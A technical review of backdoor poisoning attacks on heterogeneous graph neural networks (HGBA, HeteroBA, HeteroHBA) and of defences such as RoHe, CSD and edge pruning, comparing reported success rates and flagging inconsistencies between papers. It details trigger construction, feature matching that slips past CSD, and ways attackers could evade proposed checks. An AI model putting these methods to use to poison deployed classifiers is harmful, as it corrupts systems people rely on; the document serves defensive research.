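No edge joins two authors directly, but a metapath can link them. A metapath is a fixed sequence of node and edge types. Author–paper–author (APA) links co-authors, while author–paper–conference–paper–author (APCPA) links authors who have published at the same conference. If the matrix $B$ records who wrote which paper and $C$ records which paper appeared at which conference, the number of APCPA paths between each pair of authors is

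$$M = B\,C\,C^{\top}B^{\top}$$

If one author has two papers at a conference and another has three, six paths of the metapath author-paper-conference-paper-author connect them through that conference. Some metapaths are more informative than others. In *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary GNNs on the links from one metapath at a time. Accuracy on DBLP was 91% with shared conferences, 79% with co-authorship and 75% with shared terms.

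Suppose that Ada and Ben have never written a paper together but have both published at the same database conference. Three common models pass information between them in different ways:

- HAN, the heterogeneous graph attention network, uses metapaths that its designer specifies. With APCPA, Ben counts as Ada's direct neighbour.
- HGT, the heterogeneous graph transformer, needs no metapaths. It passes messages along the actual edges, with separate weights for each type of node and edge. Ben's information reaches Ada in four steps, through his paper, the conference and her paper.
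- SimpleHGN also follows the actual edges but has fewer parameters. It uses ordinary attention and adds a learned vector for each edge type, so that a paper can give its conference a different weight from its terms.

In simplified form, HAN computes

$$z_i = \sum_{P}\beta_P \sum_{j\in N_P(i)} \alpha_{ij}^{P}\, W x_j$$

where $N_P(i)$ contains the nodes that metapath $P$ links to node $i$, $\alpha_{ij}^P$ is the attention that node $i$ gives to neighbour $j$, and $\beta_P$ is the weight of the metapath. Only the features of the nodes at the two ends appear in the sum. The papers and conferences in between determine who is linked to whom, but their own features have no effect.

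### Older attacks on heterogeneous graphs

Chen and colleagues ran five existing attacks on three homogeneous graphs (Cora, PubMed and Flickr) and three heterogeneous ones. Besides DBLP, these were ACM, where the model classifies papers, and IMDB, where it classifies movies. They tested three ordinary GNNs on the homogeneous graphs. On the heterogeneous graphs they tested HAN, two other specialised models (RGCN and HetGNN) and the same three ordinary GNNs, applied to the links from a metapath. The attack budget was the number of added nodes and edges, as a share of those in the training set. These are the average ASRs:

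| Attack | Homogeneous, 1% budget | Heterogeneous, 1% budget | Homogeneous, 10% budget | Heterogeneous, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 35.2% | 9.7% | 93.8% | 34.3% |
| SBA-Gen | 31.5% | 63.4% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| GTA | 83.1% | 41.6% | 81.6% | 71.7% |
| UGBA | 85.0% | 31.0% | 95.3% | 41.8% |
| DPGBA | 95.6% | 73.1% | 98.5% | 76.8% |
| Average | 66.1% | 43.8% | 92.7% | 61.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that heterogeneous models are more resistant to backdoor attacks. Part of the gap comes from how they count the attacker's budget, in which each added node or edge is one change. A fully connected trigger of three nodes with one edge to its victim takes seven changes on a homogeneous graph. On ACM, two papers can only be linked through another node, such as a shared author. If each of the trigger's four links gets its own new author, the trigger takes 15 changes. On DBLP,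 an APCPA link needs three intermediate nodes and four edges, so the same trigger takes 31. With an equal budget, the attacker can therefore poison fewer than half as many victims on ACM as on a homogeneous graph, and fewer than a quarter as many on DBLP.

Models designed for heterogeneous graphs were not always more resistant than ordinary GNNs. On DBLP with a 1% budget, none of the five attacks had a success rate above 7.3% on an ordinary GNN, but DPGBA reached 100% on RGCN and HetGNN, and SBA-Gen reached 98% on HAN. Dilution may have protected the ordinary GNNs. The average conference has about 700 papers, so linking authors through shared conferences (the author-paper-conference-paper-author path, or APCPA) gives most authors hundreds of neighbours, and a few trigger nodes make little difference to the sum over those neighbours. Dilution cannot be the whole reason, because HAN also uses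 these links.

DPGBA had high averages, but on ACM it lowered the accuracy of the three specialised models from over 90% to between 52% and 61%, which a defender would probably notice.

### HGBA: a link to one particular node

Chen and colleagues' attack, HGBA, adds no nodes during training. Its trigger is a metapath link to one existing node, the trigger node. The attacker picks either the metapath on which an ordinary GNN classifies most accurately or the one that a trained HAN weights most heavily. Both methods yielded shared authors on ACM, shared conferences on DBLP and shared directors on IMDB. The trigger node is the node with the lowest betweenness centrality, meaning the one on the fewest shortest paths between other nodes. Such a node has few other connections that could obscure the pattern.

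The attacker then gives each victim the target label and one new edge, which leads to an intermediate node that already has a link to the trigger node. On ACM, this amounts to adding an author of the trigger paper to the victim paper's list of authors. At test time there are two ways to use the backdoor:

- In a self-node attack, the attacker links their own node to the trigger node in the same way. A fraudster on a cryptocurrency network could use the same smart contract as the trigger account in order to pass as legitimate.
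- In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker creates a copy of the trigger node with the same features and links it to someone else's node.

With a budget of 1%, Chen and colleagues report average ASRs of 87% on ACM, 93% on DBLP and 83% on IMDB for the self-node attack, and 90%, 93% and 89% for the indiscriminate attack. The best older attacks reached 83%, 48% and 89%. However, the paper's results for the six models give different self-node averages of 91%, 90% and 67%. On IMDB, an average of 67% would put HGBA well behind SBA-Gen and DPGBA.

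The attack also works on homogeneous graphs, where the attacker links victims directly to the trigger node. Average ASRs were 86% on Cora and 96% on PubMed, and clean accuracy fell by about two points.

HGBA adds only one edge per victim, but these edges can change the graph substantially. The average author on ACM has fewer than two papers, but if the trigger paper has one author and the attacker poisons 50 papers, that author ends up with more than 50. On DBLP, a victim who becomes a co-author of one paper also gains APCPA links to everyone else who published at that paper's conference. The model may then respond to the conference as much as to the trigger node.

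### HeteroBA and HeteroHBA: new nodes of a plausible type

*HeteroBA* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) gives each victim a new trigger node of a suitable type, such as a fake paper for an author on DBLP or a fake director for a movie on IMDB. The attack samples each feature of the new node separately from the values found among real nodes of that type. This keeps the frequency of every word realistic but does not preserve which words tend to occur together.

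The trigger node also needs ordinary-looking connections. The attacker collects nodes that lie two steps from members of the target class, by way of a node of the trigger's type. For a fake paper these are other authors, terms and conferences. One version of HeteroBA scores them by the attention that a surrogate SimpleHGN gives to each step:

$$I(a) = \sum_{v\in V_t}\sum_{u} \alpha_{au}\,\alpha_{uv}$$

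Here $a$ is the candidate, $V_t$ is the set of nodes in the target class, and $u$ runs over the nodes between $a$ and $v$. If a paper's attention weight on its conference is 0.5 and an author's attention weight on the paper is 0.4, this path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the conference's score. In the other version, the highest-scoring candidates are those whose embeddings are most similar to the other candidates' embeddings. The trigger node connects to the highest-scoring candidates of each type, with as many edges to them as an average node would have.

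Gao and Zhao poisoned 5% of the classified nodes and tested every combination of three datasets, three models and three target labels. With authors as triggers on ACM, papers on DBLP and directors on IMDB, the similarity-based version of the attack had ASRs of 60% to 100% and the attention-based version 37% to 100%. The ASR also depended on the type of trigger node, and the similarity-based version's ASR on HAN was as low as 8% when the triggers on ACM were research fields instead of authors.

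Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *HeteroHBA*, replace the sampled features with a generator that adapts the trigger to its victim, as UGBA and DPGBA do on homogeneous graphs. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker collects candidates for the trigger's connections as in HeteroBA, but scores them by how sensitive a surrogate model's predictions are to each one.
2. A generator takes the victim's features as input and outputs the trigger's features and its connections to some of the candidates. A penalty for connection patterns that are too much alike keeps the triggers from all having the same neighbours.
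3. The attacker trains the generator and a surrogate model in alternation, as in UGBA.
4. A final linear layer adjusts the features to bring their whole distribution closer to that of real nodes, while a second loss term keeps the attack effective.

During training, the attack also rescales the generated features to match the mean and standard deviation of real nodes of the same type:

$$\hat x = \sigma_{\text{clean}}\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu_{\text{clean}}$$

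If generated values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and real ones have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then a generated value of 14 becomes 0.3. Long feature vectors like UGBA's would not survive this step. The mean and standard deviation do not fix the shape of a distribution, which is why the last stage uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy that can also detect other differences. (The printed formula compares the adjusted triggers with other trigger features, although the text says that the comparison is with clean nodes.)

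On HAN, an attacker may be able to copy a real node's features exactly without weakening the attack. The fake authors, papers and directors are all in the middle of a metapath, where a standard HAN ignores features, so their links would still have the same effect.

None of the three papers reports how often its triggers fool a model trained on clean data. This omission is important because the connections chosen by HeteroBA and HeteroHBA are real evidence for the target class. A fake paper that links Ada to a machine learning conference, its usual terms and its regular authors would make her look like a machine learning researcher to any model. Some poisoning seems necessary, since HeteroBA's ASR was relatively low in most cases when Gao and Zhao poisoned only 1% of the nodes. But if the triggers often fool clean models too, removing every poisoned training node would not be enough to stop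 the attacks.

The IMDB dataset has 4,278 movies and 4,278 edges between movies and directors, so each movie presumably has one director. HGBA's shared-director trigger gives the victim movie a second, as does a fake director in the other two attacks. None of the papers tests a check for movies with two directors.

### Conflicting results for HGBA

Gao and colleagues compared HeteroHBA with HGBA. The table gives the range of ASRs over three target labels, without a defence:

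| Dataset | Attack | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | HGBA | 1.5–41.0% | 81.5–99.6% | 35.0–83.5% |
| ACM | HeteroHBA | 98.7–99.8% | 97.0–99.5% | 96.9–98.0% |
| DBLP | HGBA | 4.4–75.2% | 2.9–54.7% | 38.3–61.7% |
| DBLP | HeteroHBA | 100.0% | 90.6–98.9% | 100.0% |
| IMDB | HGBA | 0.0–9.7% | 82.8–98.9% | 93.6–98.0% |
| IMDB | HeteroHBA | 82.7–93.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In tests on the ACM dataset with one target label, the HGBA attack had a success rate of 3% against HAN and over 99% against HGT. However, Chen and colleagues measured a 100% success rate against HAN on the same dataset.

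The budgets explain some of this. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of added nodes and edges, and HGBA adds only one edge per victim. By the count above, it could poison up to 15 victims on ACM for every one poisoned with a full three-node trigger. Gao and colleagues instead fixed the number of victims at 5% of the classified nodes, so that smaller triggers would have no such advantage. The two papers also use different versions of ACM.

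HGBA's results also varied a lot between runs. Against SimpleHGN on ACM, its ASR for one label averaged 41% with a standard deviation of 54 points, so the attack must have succeeded almost every time in some runs and almost never in others. With HAN on ACM, even clean accuracy varied by about ten points between runs, which suggests that training was unstable.

### Existing defences against HGBA

Chen and colleagues tested six defences against the indiscriminate attack. Three delete edges before training. Prune and its stricter version Prune+LD rely on cosine similarity, while E-SAGE scores edges with an explainer and removes suspicious ones in several rounds. The other three are robust models. GNNGuard and RobustGCN replace an ordinary GCN, and RoHe is an addition to HAN. Only RoHe was designed for heterogeneous graphs, though it is meant to resist attacks on the graph's structure in general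 rather than backdoors. It ignores neighbours that seem unreliable given their features and the probability of reaching them by a random walk along the metapath.

The table shows ASRs, with clean accuracy in brackets. (The paper reports micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each node has one label.)

| Model | Defence | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six | None | 89.7% (88.8%) | 92.9% (88.6%) | 88.9% (58.6%) |
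| Average of six | Prune | 90.9% (88.7%) | 76.9% (79.1%) | 43.7% (53.5%) |
| Average of six | Prune+LD | 93.4% (67.1%) | 97.5% (66.4%) | 31.0% (39.4%) |
| Average of six | E-SAGE | 91.6% (85.8%) | 74.0% (75.8%) | 41.5% (52.0%) |
| HAN | None | 100.0% (89.9%) | 100.0% (91.7%) | 91.0% (60.2%) |
| HAN | RoHe | 97.3% (90.1%) | 99.9% (92.7%) | 89.3% (61.0%) |
| GCN | None | 100.0% (85.8%) | 100.0% (90.4%) | 100.0% (56.3%) |
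| GCN | GNNGuard | 99.9% (88.0%) | 99.2% (91.0%) | 99.6% (56.4%) |
| GCN | RobustGCN | 99.7% (86.5%) | 95.0% (90.9%) | 100.0% (55.8%) |

The robust models made almost no difference. RoHe may fail because it was built to limit the influence of nodes with very many connections, while HGBA is designed to use a trigger node with few. Deleting edges halved the attack success rate on IMDB but had no effect on ACM.

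Chen and colleagues applied the edge-deleting defences to the links from the attacker's own metapath. This gave the defences an advantage, since a real defender might have to guess which metapath to check. The defender might still guess correctly, because the attacker chooses the most informative one.

These defences lowered accuracy more on DBLP than on ACM, probably because of the long metapath. On a homogeneous graph, Prune deletes only the edge between two dissimilar nodes. On DBLP, two dissimilar authors may have an APCPA link through a conference, and the defence removes that link by deleting all the edges that form it. Deleting an edge between an author and a paper also removes the author's links through that paper to everyone else who published at the same conference. On DBLP, Prune lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and E-SAGE lowered it by 12.8, while HGBA still succeeded about three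 times out of four.

### CSD and its results against HeteroHBA

Gao and colleagues designed CSD because Prune and OD are poorly suited to heterogeneous graphs. Prune relies on cosine similarity, which means little between nodes of different types. In the version of DBLP that Chen and colleagues describe, author nodes have 334 features, paper nodes 4,231 and term nodes 50, so the cosine similarity between an author and a paper is undefined without some conversion. OD deletes a fixed share of the nodes and leaves the victims' false labels in place.

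CSD compares nodes only with others of the same type. For each type, it compresses the features with principal component analysis and splits the nodes into two clusters by the k-means algorithm. It then measures how clearly the clusters are separated:

$$R = \frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the clusters and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their typical radii. If $R$ is above 2, CSD treats the smaller cluster as trigger nodes and deletes all their edges. With centres 10 apart and radii of 1 and 2, $R$ is 3.3 and the defence acts. With radii of 3 and 4, it is 1.4 and the defence leaves this type alone. Finally, CSD gives every classified node that had an edge to a suspected trigger node a new label, which it takes from a majority vote among the most similar nodes of the same type.

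CSD assumes that triggers form one compact group far from everything else. If nodes of one type naturally fall into two distinct groups, CSD would cut off the smaller one. If there are only a few triggers, k-means may split the clean nodes instead and leave the triggers in one of the resulting groups.

The following ASRs are averages over HAN, HGT and SimpleHGN, calculated from the paper's results:

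| Attack | Defence | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeteroHBA | None | 98.4% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| HeteroHBA | CSD | 98.4% | 98.1% | 87.8% |
| HeteroHBA | OD | 88.6% | 99.0% | 71.1% |
| HeteroHBA | Prune | 89.1% | 95.1% | 81.4% |
| UGBA | CSD | 5.8% | 33.3% | 14.0% |
| DPGBA | CSD | 7.3% | 32.8% | 14.0% |

HeteroHBA's ASR on ACM and DBLP is the same to the last digit with and without CSD, for every model and target label. Most likely $R$ never exceeded 2, so CSD did nothing. This would be expected, because HeteroHBA matches the statistics of real features and CSD relies only on those statistics. When Gao and colleagues removed both feature-matching steps, the ASR under CSD dropped sharply. They also tried a version that used an autoencoder to keep the features in distribution. Its ASR under CSD averaged 99% on ACM, but only 33% on DBLP and 19% on IMDB.

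OD weakened HeteroHBA more than CSD did on ACM and IMDB, even though CSD was meant to improve on OD. In these tests, the defender trained a separate autoencoder for each node type. An attack success rate of 71% is far from a successful defence. Gao and colleagues do not state what share of nodes or edges OD and Prune removed, or how Prune compared feature vectors of different lengths.

CSD's effect on older attacks is harder to judge because the paper does not report the ASR of UGBA or DPGBA without a defence. Gao and Zhao measured UGBA without a defence. On ACM, its ASR was 95% to 100% against HGT and SimpleHGN, so the 0.5% to 10% measured under CSD would be a real success. On DBLP, its ASR against these models was only 3% to 18% without a defence, but 39% to 63% in the later paper with CSD. A defence should not raise the ASR, so the two papers probably adapted UGBA to heterogeneous graphs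 differently. Their results for CGBA, a clean-label attack that changes only features, differ just as much. With HAN on ACM and the same target label, its ASR was 94% in one paper and 17% in the other.

Some clean accuracies in the HeteroHBA paper cannot be right as reported. On IMDB, the attack supposedly raised SimpleHGN's accuracy by 15 to 25 points, but the paper gives 79% for the unpoisoned model, so the largest gain would bring the accuracy to 104%. The comparison must have used a different clean model.

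Gao and colleagues write, only in their conclusion, that defences based on edge perturbation also noticeably reduce HeteroHBA's effectiveness. They do not say which defences, how far the ASR fell or what happened to clean accuracy. The observation is plausible, since RIGBD's random edge dropping exposes DPGBA's in-distribution triggers on homogeneous graphs.

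## What a defence for heterogeneous graphs would need

Most defences compare nodes' features, count edges or watch how predictions change. On a heterogeneous graph, nodes of different types may have no features in common, one added edge can create dozens of metapath links, and most nodes have no predicted class. The table gives a possible repair for each problem. ("Relation" means a type of edge, such as the one between authors and papers.)

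| Defence | Problem when nodes have types | Possible repair | Tests against backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | An author and a conference have no shared features to compare | Compare nodes of one type along a metapath | Weak against HGBA on ACM and DBLP |
| OD | A rare type can look like an anomaly | One threshold per type | Weak against HeteroHBA |
| PRAETORIAN | Many direct neighbours have no predicted class | Measure influence at the classified nodes | None known |
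| RIGBD | Random dropping destroys long metapaths | One dropping rate per relation | None known |
| Certificates | One edge can create many metapath links | One budget per relation | None known |

The last three repairs are inferred from how the defences work. The best-tested idea comes from research on a different threat, in which the attacker changes the graph only at test time.

### One added edge, 63 new links

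*Robust Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which paper 1 has two authors, one of whom also wrote paper 2 and the other paper 3. An attacker adds a third author, who has 63 other papers. Under the metapath paper–author–paper (PAP), this increases paper 1's neighbours from three (itself, paper 2 and paper 3) to 66.

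The same count works for any graph. If the matrix $B$ records who wrote which paper, $M = BB^{\top}$ counts the PAP paths between papers. Adding an edge between paper $p$ and author $a$ changes it by

$$\Delta M = e_p b_a^{\top} + b_a e_p^{\top} + e_p e_p^{\top}$$

where $b_a$ marks the author's existing papers and $e_p$ has a 1 for paper $p$ and zeros elsewhere. In the example, this adds 63 paths from paper 1 to the author's other papers, 63 in the opposite direction and one from paper 1 to itself. One edge has created 127 paths, or 63 links between different papers.

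How much the new papers matter depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues compare HAN with MAGNN and GTN. All three use metapaths, but only MAGNN and GTN count the paths between two nodes. The table assumes that all papers have the same features, so attention weights them equally. The random walk steps from paper 1 to one of its authors, then to one of that author's papers.

| Weighting | Paper 1 itself | Papers 2 and 3 | The 63 new papers |
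|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 33.9% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| HAN | 1.5% | 3.0% | 95.5% |
| MAGNN and GTN | 4.4% | 2.9% | 92.6% |

A third author added to a paper should have about a third of the influence, as in the random walk. HAN gives nearly all the influence to the new author's papers because it skips the author and treats every paper at the end of a path as a direct neighbour.

### RoHe's attention purifier

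RoHe, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built on this observation, removes unreliable metapath neighbours before HAN combines their messages. For node $v$ and neighbour $u$, it calculates

$$s_{vu} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(P_{vu}\,(h_v \cdot h_u)\big)$$

where $P_{vu}$ is the random-walk probability of reaching $u$ from $v$ along the metapath, and $h_v$ and $h_u$ are the nodes' features after a learned transformation for their type. RoHe keeps the $T$ neighbours with the highest scores and gives the others an attention weight of exactly zero. Ordinary attention always leaves a small positive weight, and 63 small weights add up.

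In the example, $P$ is 1/6 for paper 2 and 1/192 for each new paper. A new paper would need a dot product 32 times as large as paper 2's to get the same score. With $T = 3$ and equal positive dot products, RoHe keeps papers 1, 2 and 3.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 500 test nodes per dataset, using the model's gradients to choose which edges to add. The table gives HAN's accuracy. Jaccard, a simpler defence, removes neighbours with dissimilar features. It does not work on Aminer, a citation dataset whose nodes have only identity numbers as features.

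| Dataset | Defence | No attack | 1 added edge | 5 added edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | None | 92.6% | 52.8% | 24.0% |
| ACM | Jaccard | 91.8% | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| ACM | RoHe | 92.0% | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| DBLP | None | 94.2% | 33.2% | 6.0% |
| DBLP | Jaccard | 93.4% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| DBLP | RoHe | 94.2% | 93.6% | 80.8% |
| Aminer | None | 88.2% | 34.6% | 10.2% |
| Aminer | RoHe | 83.8% | 84.0% | 80.2% |

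RoHe needs both the random-walk probability and the cut-off. On DBLP with five added edges, the probability alone left accuracy at 22% and the cut-off alone at 70%. Jaccard did better than the paper's description of "limited improvement" suggests, since it came within one point of RoHe in the same setting.

These attacks mostly linked the target to a hub, a node with very many edges, which is the case RoHe handles best. An attack through an author with only one other paper would be harder to stop. If paper 1 gained such an author, the author's other paper would become a neighbour with $P = 1/6$, the same as paper 2. HGBA can do this at test time by linking a copy of its trigger paper to the victim through an author with no other papers. RoHe also learns its feature transformation from the training labels, so false labels could cause it to give the trigger a high score.

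The formula also has a weakness when dot products are negative. With a dot product of −2, a genuine neighbour with $P = 1/6$ scores 0.42, while a neighbour reached through the hub scores 0.50. Among dissimilar neighbours, RoHe therefore ranks those reached through the hub, which it was meant to remove, above genuine ones.

The code repository, BUPT-GAMMA's *RoHe*, contains separate notebooks for attacking HAN and HAN with RoHe, so the researchers probably attacked the defended model directly. But a neighbour that the cut-off removes has no effect on the gradient, so a gradient-based attacker has little guidance. An attacker who tried authors with few papers might do better. *Blackknife* (2026), which presents new rewiring attacks, says the robustness of heterogeneous models to structural changes has not been explored enough.

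### Comparing nodes with others of their type

Cosine similarity needs two feature vectors of the same kind, but DBLP's 20 conferences have no features. A defender can instead compare the two authors at the ends of a metapath. Chen and colleagues adapted Prune in this way, but deleting edges also removed many genuine links. RoHe avoids this by ignoring one metapath neighbour and leaving the edges in place. However, this approach can't be applied to HGT and SimpleHGN, because they don't use metapath neighbours.

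The defender would also need metapaths for node types that the model does not classify. On DBLP, HeteroHBA's fake papers lie between authors, so comparing authors never examines the papers' features. Comparing each paper with the same author's other papers would examine them. HeteroHBA makes a fake paper resemble papers in general, but its loss has no term that makes it resemble the victim's own papers. An attacker could add such a term, much as UGBA does for edges. The comparison would also raise false alarms for genuine authors who change fields.

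Outlier detection (OD) may delete nodes of rare types because they are rare, not because they are poisoned. Only 20 of DBLP's 26,128 nodes are conferences, so an autoencoder trained on all node types together has few conferences to learn from and may reconstruct them badly. OD's 3% quota would let it delete 784 nodes, which could include all 20 conferences. Deleting them would cut every link between authors through a shared conference.

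A separate threshold for each type prevents this but is too coarse for small types, since three per cent of 20 conferences is less than one node. A p-value like TCF's has a similar problem, because with 20 reference nodes it cannot fall below 1/21, or 4.8%. A person could check every node of such a small type.

A defence could also set a separate threshold for the number of edges in each relation. Gao and colleagues give each HeteroHBA trigger as many links to each neighbouring type as a real node at the 90th percentile has. None of these counts is unusual alone, but all the triggers share the same combination. On DBLP, poisoning 5% of the author nodes would create about 200 fake papers with identical link counts. A defender could look for this pattern, though an attacker could easily remove it by drawing the counts at random from real papers.

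### Measuring influence and dropping edges

PRAETORIAN masks a node's features and measures how far its neighbours' predictions move. On DBLP only authors have predictions, and HGBA's trigger author has only papers as direct neighbours, so there is nothing to measure. The defender could look further, at the set $C(u)$ of authors whom node $u$ can reach along the model's metapaths:

$$S(u) = \text{average of the } q \text{ largest values of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p_v,\, p_v^{-u}\big) \text{ for } v \in C(u)$$

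Here $p_v$ is the prediction for author $v$, $p_v^{-u}$ is the prediction after the defender removes all of $u$'s edges, and $q$ is a small number such as 3. Averaging over all of $C(u)$ would hide most triggers. If a node reaches 500 authors and changes only one author's prediction, by 2.65, the average change is 0.005. With $q = 3$ it is about 0.9. However, a genuine paper can also score highly if its authors have few other papers.

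Removing edges instead of masking features matters for HAN because HAN ignores the features of nodes in the middle of a metapath. Masking the features of a fake paper inserted by HeteroHBA would not change HAN's predictions, even if that paper were the only reason HAN predicted the target label.

RIGBD's random edge dropping also needs adjusting. When it drops edges at its usual rate of 50%, a PAP path has a 25% chance of keeping both edges, and an APCPA path has a 6% chance of keeping all four. Predictions for clean nodes could therefore change almost as much as predictions for victims, although an author node with hundreds of such paths may keep enough of them for its prediction to stay stable.

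A defender who trusts the links between papers and conferences could drop only author–paper edges, at a rate of 29%. Each APCPA path contains two of these edges, so it would survive about half the time. A trigger that depends on one author–paper edge would still have a 99.9% chance of losing it at least once in 20 runs.

### Certificates and budgets

No certificate designed for heterogeneous graphs appears to have been published. *AuditVotes* (2025) divides existing certificates for GNNs into those that add random noise and those that split the graph into fixed parts, and both kinds treat all edges alike.

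A certificate for five changed edges remains valid on a heterogeneous graph if it counts the original edges. To use an ordinary GNN, however, the defender must first convert the graph into metapath links, and a certificate that counts those links is misleading. In the PAP example, adding one author creates 63 links, so a guarantee against five changed links would not cover even that single addition.

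A budget for each relation would describe the attacker more accurately:

$$\mathcal{A}(G) = \big\{\tilde G : \|\tilde B_r - B_r\|_0 \le m_r \text{ for every relation } r\big\}$$

where $B_r$ is the matrix of edges in relation $r$ and the norm counts changed entries. A bibliographic database might allow ten false authorships but no false conferences. There are precedents on untyped graphs. In one set of results from *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021), the average guarantee for a GNN called H2GCN covered 3.9 deleted edges but only 0.46 added ones. That imbalance is bad news for defenders, since most backdoors add edges.

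The noise would need a separate rate for each relation too. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) deletes each edge with probability 0.4 and adds an edge between any unconnected pair with probability 0.001. In Chen and colleagues' version of ACM, adding edges at that rate would create about 18,000 false authorships alongside 9,949 real ones, but only about 170 false subject links alongside 3,025 real ones. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) avoids this by only deleting edges. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) is another possible starting point. It adds noise to a random subset of a graph's nodes, and a defender might restrict that subset to node types that an attacker can alter.

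Splitting the graph creates a different problem, because it separates the edges of a path. If a hash function assigns each edge separately to one of 30 subgraphs, the two edges of a PAP path land in the same subgraph only one time in 30, and the four edges of an APCPA path only one time in 27,000. The defender could instead assign each author–paper edge by hashing the author alone, which would keep all PAP paths intact. Any number of false papers attached to one author would then affect only one vote. But a paper with three authors would have author links in at most three subgraphs, so co-authorship would have no effect on most votes.

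### When the trigger reuses an existing node

HGBA is a hard test for these repairs because it adds no nodes during training. In the earlier ACM example, 50 victims all gain the trigger paper's only author. If this author has written nothing else, the 50 new edges create up to 1,275 PAP links, because the victims are also linked to each other.

An author would stand out if their papers shared a label but differed in content. A long list of papers proves little by itself, since the version of ACM in the RoHe experiments includes a real author with 63. A shared label is not suspicious on its own either, because most researchers stay in one field. Each ACM paper also has one subject, and ordinary GNNs classify about 77% of papers correctly from shared subjects alone. For 50 genuine papers with the same label, a subject-based model should therefore agree with about 38 of the labels. If the 50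 papers are instead victims from the other two classes, it should agree with only about six, assuming its errors fall evenly between the wrong classes.

This check is untested, and it needs a metapath the attacker has not altered. On DBLP, all three standard metapaths start with an author's own papers, so a false authorship affects them all. A clean-label version of HGBA would also pass the check, because the subjects and labels would agree. At test time, the defender could still search for papers with identical features, since HGBA's indiscriminate attack copies the trigger node. The attacker might respond by changing a few features in each copy.

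An attacker could also spread the links out. If the trigger paper had ten authors and each gained five victims, the attack would add only 150 links and no author would look unusually productive. The trigger paper would still have 50 PAP neighbours with the target label, so the defender would have to apply the check to papers as well as authors.

An attacker could also hide the victims among a prolific author's genuine papers. Chen and colleagues found that well-connected trigger nodes worked nearly as well as peripheral ones on ACM and DBLP. But RoHe gives links through such an author a low score, so combining RoHe with the label check would make both choices harder for the attacker.

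An attacker can also plant a backdoor without adding a trigger node. Gao and colleagues tested a variant of HeteroHBA that links victims to existing nodes selected from a pool. Without a defence, its ASR for both HGT and SimpleHGN averaged more than 99% on ACM and DBLP and about 85% on IMDB. For HAN, it averaged 30% on ACM, 73% on DBLP and 42% on IMDB. They report no results for any defence against this variant.

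A larger pool would spread the links further. In the standard HeteroHBA attack on DBLP, about 200 triggers would give each node in the pool an average of about 100 new links if the pool had twice as many nodes as each trigger has links, and about 13 if it had 16 times as many. The ASR stayed between 97% and 100% across this range, so attackers can make the shared neighbours much less conspicuous with almost no loss of attack success.

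## Why the same defence gets different scores

A single test of a repair for heterogeneous graphs might not show whether it works, because even on homogeneous graphs, two groups can get opposite results from the same defence and attack. In May 2026, Pan and colleagues reported that RIGBD, the defence based on random edge dropping, reduced GTA's ASR on OGB-arxiv to 0%. In the same month, Yang and colleagues reported an ASR of 94.6% for the same attack, defence, graph and number of victims.

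### Two papers, two rankings

Pan and colleagues proposed CoGBD, and Yang and colleagues proposed PRAETORIAN, so RIGBD was a competing method in both papers. Both groups also tested OD, Prune and GNNGuard. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks on four graphs, calculated from the papers' results.

| Defence | CoGBD paper | PRAETORIAN paper |
|---|---|---|
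| None | 98% | 95% |
| RIGBD | 5% | 65% |
| OD | 43% | 56% |
| GNNGuard | 48% | 40% |
| Prune | 49% | 74% |

Of these four defences, RIGBD looks best in one paper and GNNGuard in the other. The individual results for RIGBD and OD show where the groups disagree. In each pair, the CoGBD paper's figure comes first.

| Graph | Victims | Attack | ASR under RIGBD | ASR under OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 / 10 | GTA | 9.7% / 57.7% | 59.6% / 98.5% |
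| Cora | 40 / 10 | UGBA | 13.2% / 92.5% | 0.0% / 57.4% |
| Cora | 40 / 10 | DPGBA | 12.4% / 75.5% | 94.1% / 94.2% |
| PubMed | 160 / 40 | GTA | 2.3% / 77.9% | 40.0% / 94.9% |
| PubMed | 160 / 40 | UGBA | 11.8% / 95.5% | 23.5% / 52.3% |
| PubMed | 160 / 40 | DPGBA | 1.6% / 95.9% | 99.6% / 92.8% |
| Flickr | 160 / 160 | GTA | 0.0% / 44.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Flickr | 160 / 160 | UGBA | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
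| Flickr | 160 / 160 | DPGBA | 9.8% / 85.7% | 99.3% / 90.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 / 565 | GTA | 0.0% / 94.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 / 565 | UGBA | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 / 565 | DPGBA | 0.0% / 61.5% | 96.9% / 94.0% |

Differences in how the groups calculate the attack success rate (ASR) cannot explain gaps this large. Yang and colleagues leave out test nodes from the target class, but including them would usually raise the ASR and could not turn 94.6% into 0%.

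### Victim counts explain only part of it

Pan and colleagues used four times as many victims as Yang and colleagues on Cora and PubMed, but the same number on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Across all four defences, the two groups' scores differ by more than 25 points in 16 of 24 comparisons on Cora and PubMed, but in only six of 24 on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Victim counts may therefore matter, although Cora and PubMed are also the two smallest graphs. Victim counts cannot explain the six large gaps on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, four of which involve RIGBD.

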